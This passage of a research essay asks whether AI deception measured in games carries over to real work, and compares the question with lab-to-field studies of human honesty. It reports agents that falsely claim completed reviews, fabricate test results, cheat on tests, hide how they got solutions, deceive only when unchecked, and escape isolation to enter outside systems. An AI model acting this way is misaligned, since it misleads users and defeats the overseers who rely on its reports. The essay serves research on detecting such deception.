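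Whether or not the false reports are careless, they hide real failures. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file.

It is also harder than in a game to identify the source of any gain from deceiving. An honest agent could have read more files or admitted the gap, and the prompt attached no penalty to either. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in earlier training, because reinforcement learning can make models sensitive to what they believe graders reward. If graders often reward reports that look complete, the model may have learned to write such reports even when nobody is scoring it. A calculation of the gain based only on the current task's rules would leave out this effect of training.

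### Do models that cheat also invent answers?

Some dishonest habits may appear together across tasks. Researchers gave 20 models a coding problem with an impossible requirement, since a faulty test treated 7 as not prime. A model could pass by writing code to fit the test instead of solving the problem. The researchers also asked the models how to use "durc", a command-line tool that doesn't exist. Models that invented instructions for it also tended to cheat on the coding problem.

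The correlation was statistically significant, but it came mostly from models at the extremes, with little pattern among those in the middle. OpenAI and Google models tended to have high rates of both, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had low rates of both. The correlation may reflect a general readiness to bluff, or some developers may have worked harder on both problems. Another comparison used a more realistic measure of overconfidence, whether a model mentions a failed test when it describes its own code changes. That correlation was only moderate, and the sample was too small to confirm it.

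A habit that a model shows across solitary tasks may not carry over to a competitive game. In another task, a model had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and it could cheat by reading the file that held the answer. Most models cheated far less when the researchers told them they were racing a human. They may have been reluctant to harm a person or found the race suspicious.

### What agents have hidden in practice

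There is less evidence from actual work, but agents' misleading reports about their own work are prominent in it. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.6% of misalignment episodes. This is a share of the problems found, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary session includes a false report. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a user of the coding service Replit reported that its agent had fabricated data and test results to conceal failures.

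In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that five models had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it. The deception came after the cheating and concerned how the model had obtained its result. An impostor in Among Us also gives a false account of its own actions, but the game's rules required those actions.

The evaluation organisation METR investigated a larger incident in August 2026, in which OpenAI agents that should have run in isolation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Casey and colleagues, METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and some had tested ways to hide how they obtained their solutions. Smyth and colleagues add that the agents were trying to game the system that evaluated them, so any concealment would have been aimed at the evaluator.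 Testing a way to hide something is weaker evidence than a successful deception, although it suggests more planning than a careless summary does.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion in its September 2026 review of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. It judged the models reckless because they discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. A model could therefore do well on every honesty test described here and still commit serious misconduct of this kind. In a separate case, Claude Mythos 5 did deceive a real person when it created fake accounts to pressure a software developer.

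Some experiments resemble both a game and a job. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes a simulated business tender in which agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities to win, and kept up the deception when told to try again. In another test, agents hid their failure at a task by simulating results and fabricating files. Reuters identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that describe deception or other worrying behaviour by agents using Chinese models. Most cases came from controlled experiments, many of them designed to expose failures, so the number of studies can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

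### What the games leave out

Each of these behaviours has a rough counterpart in a game, but the games omit different parts of the situation.

| Behaviour at work | Closest counterpart in a game | What the game leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have read unopened files | An impostor pretends to do tasks in Among Us | A user who set the task and would accept an honest account of the gap |
| Denying a refund that the company owes | The informed player in Four Bridges denies having a secret | A written policy that the customer can check |
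| Overstating abilities to win a tender | A player in *Diplomacy* promises support it won't give | A client who later needs the work done |
| Hiding how a solution was obtained | An impostor gives a false alibi | An evaluator outside the game, whose rules the agent has broken |

The tender is most like the games, because it has rivals, a prize and private information. An agent that negotiates or bids for a client faces much the same incentives as a player, so results from *Diplomacy* or Four Bridges are more relevant to that agent than to one that reviews code.

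Of the kinds of deception that occur at work, false reports about completed work least resemble deception in games. They usually mislead the user, who wants the agent to succeed. In most games, an agent can deceive only other players, and the person who set up the game learns everything from the logs. A model could be willing to deceive opponents but careful with its user, or honest with other players but careless in its reports. Terra's results look more like the second pattern.

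At work, an agent can also usually stop and ask for help, which many games don't allow. In the coding problem with the faulty test, letting one model ask the user questions cut its cheating rate from 12.2% to 0.4%. A game that forces the player to either deceive or lose will therefore overstate how often the same model would cheat when it can ask for help.

Games also rarely capture how a task's difficulty affects cheating. Smyth and colleagues note that METR saw more cheating on its hardest tasks, where honest work is least likely to succeed. In a hidden-role game, the impostor cannot win honestly at any level of difficulty, while in Four Bridges telling the truth takes one short sentence. Neither tests what a model does when it has to write a report on a problem it has worked on for hours and failed to solve.

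## What evidence would show that game results transfer?

The comparisons between games and work so far rely on tests that different researchers designed for different purposes. A better study would test the same models on a game and a work task with the same incentive, and its designers would state beforehand which results would count against transfer. Similar studies that economists have run on people suggest what to expect.

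### Dice, bus fares and donations

Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, recruited 244 passengers as they got off trams and buses in Lyon. Each passenger rolled a die inside a sealed cup, where nobody else could see it, and reported the colour. The three colours were equally likely, and blue paid nothing, yellow €3 and red €5. Afterwards, an assistant offered each passenger a free day pass in exchange for their used ticket, which showed who had travelled without one.

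The 102 passengers without a ticket reported red 64% of the time, and the 142 passengers with a ticket reported it 46% of the time. If a share x of a group always reports red and the rest are honest, the group reports red at a rate of x + (1 − x)/3. By this calculation, 46% of the passengers without a ticket and 19% of those with one lied to get the top payment.

The groups clearly differ, but a passenger's die report is weak evidence of whether they had a ticket. In each group, 65 people reported red, so an inspector who suspected everyone who reported red would be wrong half the time. The correlation between reporting red and having no ticket is only about 0.18.

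Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, found even less evidence of transfer. They had 363 people play seven games about sharing, trust and cooperation. On another day, as the players left the laboratory, an assistant asked each of them for one kind of help, such as carrying boxes, lending a phone or giving to charity. Only one of 48 correlations between the games and these situations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, so the study could have missed weak relationships. But combining the three requests for money gave a group of 180, and they still found no significant correlation with any of the games.

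Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez added a review of earlier research when they published the study in 2019. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation in that review was 0.14. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tried to raise it by making a game more like real life. In their basic game, a student divided €5 with another student. They changed the recipient to a charity, then made the players earn the money by typing, and finally had them give coins to a collector at the laboratory door. A few days later, the same students met a collector for a different charity in a university square. Some weeks after that, they received an email about volunteering.

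| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Divide money with a student | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Divide money with a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Earn the money first | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Earn it and give in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The last version of the game predicted donations well, but by then playing it was almost the same act as donating. It didn't predict interest in volunteering, which had a correlation of only 0.02 with donations outside the laboratory.

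A game about refunds might predict how agents handle refunds but not whether they claim to have read files they never opened. If researchers have to turn a game into an office task before it predicts office behaviour, they might as well test agents on an office task directly.

### What is different about models

Models are easier to test than people in some ways. The die-roll experiment could detect lying only across a group of people, but a game's record shows which of a model's statements were false. Researchers can also run a model hundreds of times with no memory of earlier runs.

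It is harder to hide a test from a model than from a person. The passengers in Lyon had decided whether to buy a ticket before they heard of the study, but a model may recognise even a realistic simulated office as artificial.

The Lyon study also suggests how scrutiny can distort results. Passengers played a second game, choosing whether to buy tickets for an imaginary bus with no inspectors. Some passengers had no real ticket but said they never travelled without one. They reported red as often as the other fare-dodgers, yet they skipped the fare on only 23% of imaginary trips, compared with 55% for fare-dodgers who admitted the habit. Dai and colleagues suggest that these passengers cared about their image and behaved better in the bus game because the researchers could check their choices there. A model that deceives only when it expects not to be checked could look honest in the same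 way.

A model's behaviour also depends on its harness and prompt, so researchers have to keep these as similar as possible across settings. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of a different harness or prompt for a failure to transfer.

### Which correlations should be high?

A strong correlation between deception in a game and deception at work may not show that game results transfer. If both tests reward general skill, for example, the most capable models may get the highest deception scores in both. Skill could also hide a real relationship if it raises deception in one test and lowers it in the other. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models tended to deceive less when reporting on tools under temptation, but slightly more when coding.

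Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to check for such problems. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Here the traits could be deception and general skill, and the methods a game and an office task. The deception score would be the share of runs in which the model deceives someone, and the skill score would be how well it performs when deception has no advantage. These invented figures show a good result:

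| | Deception, game | Skill, game | Deception, office | Skill, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, game | (0.90) | | | |
| Skill, game | 0.30 | (0.90) | | |
| Deception, office | **0.65** | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Skill, office | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.25 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two rounds of the same test, and should be the highest in the table. The bold figures compare the same trait in different settings, and should also be high if a model's score in the game carries over to the office. The other four figures compare different traits and should be clearly lower. If 0.30 and 0.25 were as high as the bold figures, the scores might depend mainly on the setting, such as how well a model handles the game's rules.

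Suppose instead that the game's deception score had a correlation of 0.75 with skill in the game, 0.60 with skill in the office and only 0.20 with deception in the office. The score would then mostly measure skill rather than deception. This could easily happen if the score were an impostor's win rate.

Unreliable tests also weaken correlations. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. Running each model more times largely solves this problem, but it doesn't increase the number of models.

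### Why a dozen models are too few

Researchers usually test for a correlation at the 5% level, which means accepting a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm when there is no correlation. They also commonly aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that is real. With n models, the smallest correlation r that meets both standards is given approximately by

½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = 2.80/√(n − 3)

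With 12 models, the right side is 0.93 and r is 0.73. The same formula gives the number of models needed for other correlations:

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 8 |
| 0.73 | 12 |
| 0.65, as in the most realistic donation game | 16 |
| 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.18, as in the die task | 240 |
| 0.14, the average in the review of human studies | 400 |

A study of 12 models could easily miss a correlation between game results and behavior elsewhere that is strong enough to be useful, so finding no correlation would be weak evidence against transfer. Even if the observed correlation were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.57 to 0.57. To rule out a correlation above 0.3, researchers would need more than 40 models, even if they again observed a correlation of zero.

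These calculations assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer often share data and training methods. Xu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 responded to each kind of temptation in nearly the same way. Suppose that 12 models come from four developers, with three from each, and that scores for models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.7 on both tests. The effective number of models is then roughly

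12/(1 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 6

With six independent models, a correlation has to be about 0.92 to meet the same standards.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing each model with itself under different incentives. To distinguish a 20% rate of deception from a 30% rate, they need about 290 runs under each condition, which is practical for most models. If a larger reward for deceiving has the same effect on a model in the game and in the office, that is good evidence that the game results transfer for that model. It doesn't show that the game results would correctly rank models that nobody has tested in the office.

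### From a game to an office in small steps

A full study could start with the incentive in Four Bridges, where an informed player who warns the others about the deadly room may have to share a safe one. Researchers would keep this conflict but gradually replace the game around it:

| Version | What the model faces |
|---|---|
| Abstract game | Four players choose among four rooms for points, and one player knows which room is bad |
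| Game with an office story | The rooms become storage units, one of which leaks, but the rounds and points remain |
| Simulated office | Agents for four departments use email and a booking system, and storage costs replace points |
| Long office task | The agent finds the leak in one of many maintenance files while doing other work |
| Deployment | Agents do comparable work for real users |

If deception disappears between two neighbouring versions of a game, researchers can look for the cause in what changed between them. For instance, if it disappears when the points are removed, the model was probably just playing the game.

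Every version would also vary the gain from deceiving, for example by changing how much a department loses by sharing a unit. Deception would score slightly worse than honesty in some runs and slightly or much better in others. The agent would always have an honest option with little downside, such as reporting the leak and asking the building manager for another unit. Researchers would have to choose the incentives carefully, because a test can't distinguish models that all deceive. Xu and colleagues had this problem with their long projects, where five of nine models deceived more than 90% of the time under temptation.

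The booking system would make deception easier to identify. If an agent avoids the leaking unit but tells another department that the unit is dry, its action contradicts its statement. Smith and colleagues consider such contradictions the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent, and note that models in ordinary conversations have no separate actions to compare with their words.

Concealment is harder to label. Xu and colleagues' AI judge agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 cases, and the disagreements were mainly about concealment. Researchers should therefore have people check the concealment cases.

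### Predictions that could fail

The researchers would publish their predictions before testing the models in the office. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) explain why in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*. If a game fails to predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, its defenders can say it was never meant to, and if it succeeds, they can easily find a resemblance that explains the result. To leave less room for this, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla collected the real situations that economists expect each game to predict.

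For AI models, the predictions should name the behaviour, the size of the effect and the result that would count as failure. A study that covered all four claims could use tests such as these:

| Claim | Test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can deceive | Record what listeners believe before and after the model's messages | Listeners form false beliefs in the office as well as the game | Even when told to deceive, the model fools listeners only in the game |
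| Models tend to deceive | Offer a cheap honest option and vary the gain from deceiving | Models that deceive more in the game also deceive more in the office and in deployment | The game doesn't predict which models deceive, or larger gains increase deception only in the game |
| A detector or remedy works | Develop it on the game alone, then apply it unchanged to the office | The detector still finds deception, or the remedy reduces it without harming the agent's work | The detector does no better than chance, or the remedy has no effect |
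| Training spreads | Train one copy of a model on a game that rewards deception and another on a version that rewards honesty | The copy that learned to deceive becomes more deceptive in the office than the other copy | The copies' rates differ by less than a small margin chosen beforehand, such as three percentage points |

A statistically insignificant result would count against one of the claims only if the study had enough runs or models to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

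The detector would also need to be tested on cases labeled without the model's written reasoning. Researchers often read that reasoning to decide whether a model was deceptive. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector tested only on such cases may be detecting the written plan to deceive, and would then miss a model that deceives without writing one. The booking system would help here too, because researchers could label some cases from the agent's actions alone.

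### Getting the evidence from real use

Deployment records are the most valuable part of the study and the hardest to obtain. AI companies and their customers hold most of these records, which contain private messages and business secrets. To protect this information, a company could run the researchers' published analysis on its own records and release only the totals, with an outside auditor checking the work.

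Serious deception may also be rare. Suppose agents running on one model conceal a known fault in one session per 1,000, and agents running on another do so in two per 1,000. Researchers would need about 23,500 comparable sessions for each model to detect this difference by the same standards as before. People also give different models different work, so a model might have a high rate of deception only because its tasks are harder. Smith and colleagues expect deception in real use to be at least as hard to label as deception in constructed tests, because there are more possible explanations for what a model did.

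Researchers can't ethically solve these problems by adding temptations to real customers' tasks, because a successful deception could cost someone money or damage their property. They could instead recruit people who agree beforehand that an agent may mislead them, and explain the test afterwards. But these people would have agreed to something like a game, and they may be more suspicious than ordinary customers. The test could still be realistic for the model, as long as researchers don't tell it about the agreement and it doesn't infer that one exists.

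Training a model to deceive also creates a risk, so researchers would have to keep the trained copy away from real users and outside systems. A company may replace a model before a long study of it ends, and developers may train later models on the published tests, which would make good scores less informative. Researchers could keep some scenarios secret and publish only a cryptographic hash of them in advance, so they could later prove that the scenarios hadn't changed.

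Outside researchers could begin without any company's records. They can already run the four versions on many models before deployment, and use open models for the parts that need access to activations or further training.
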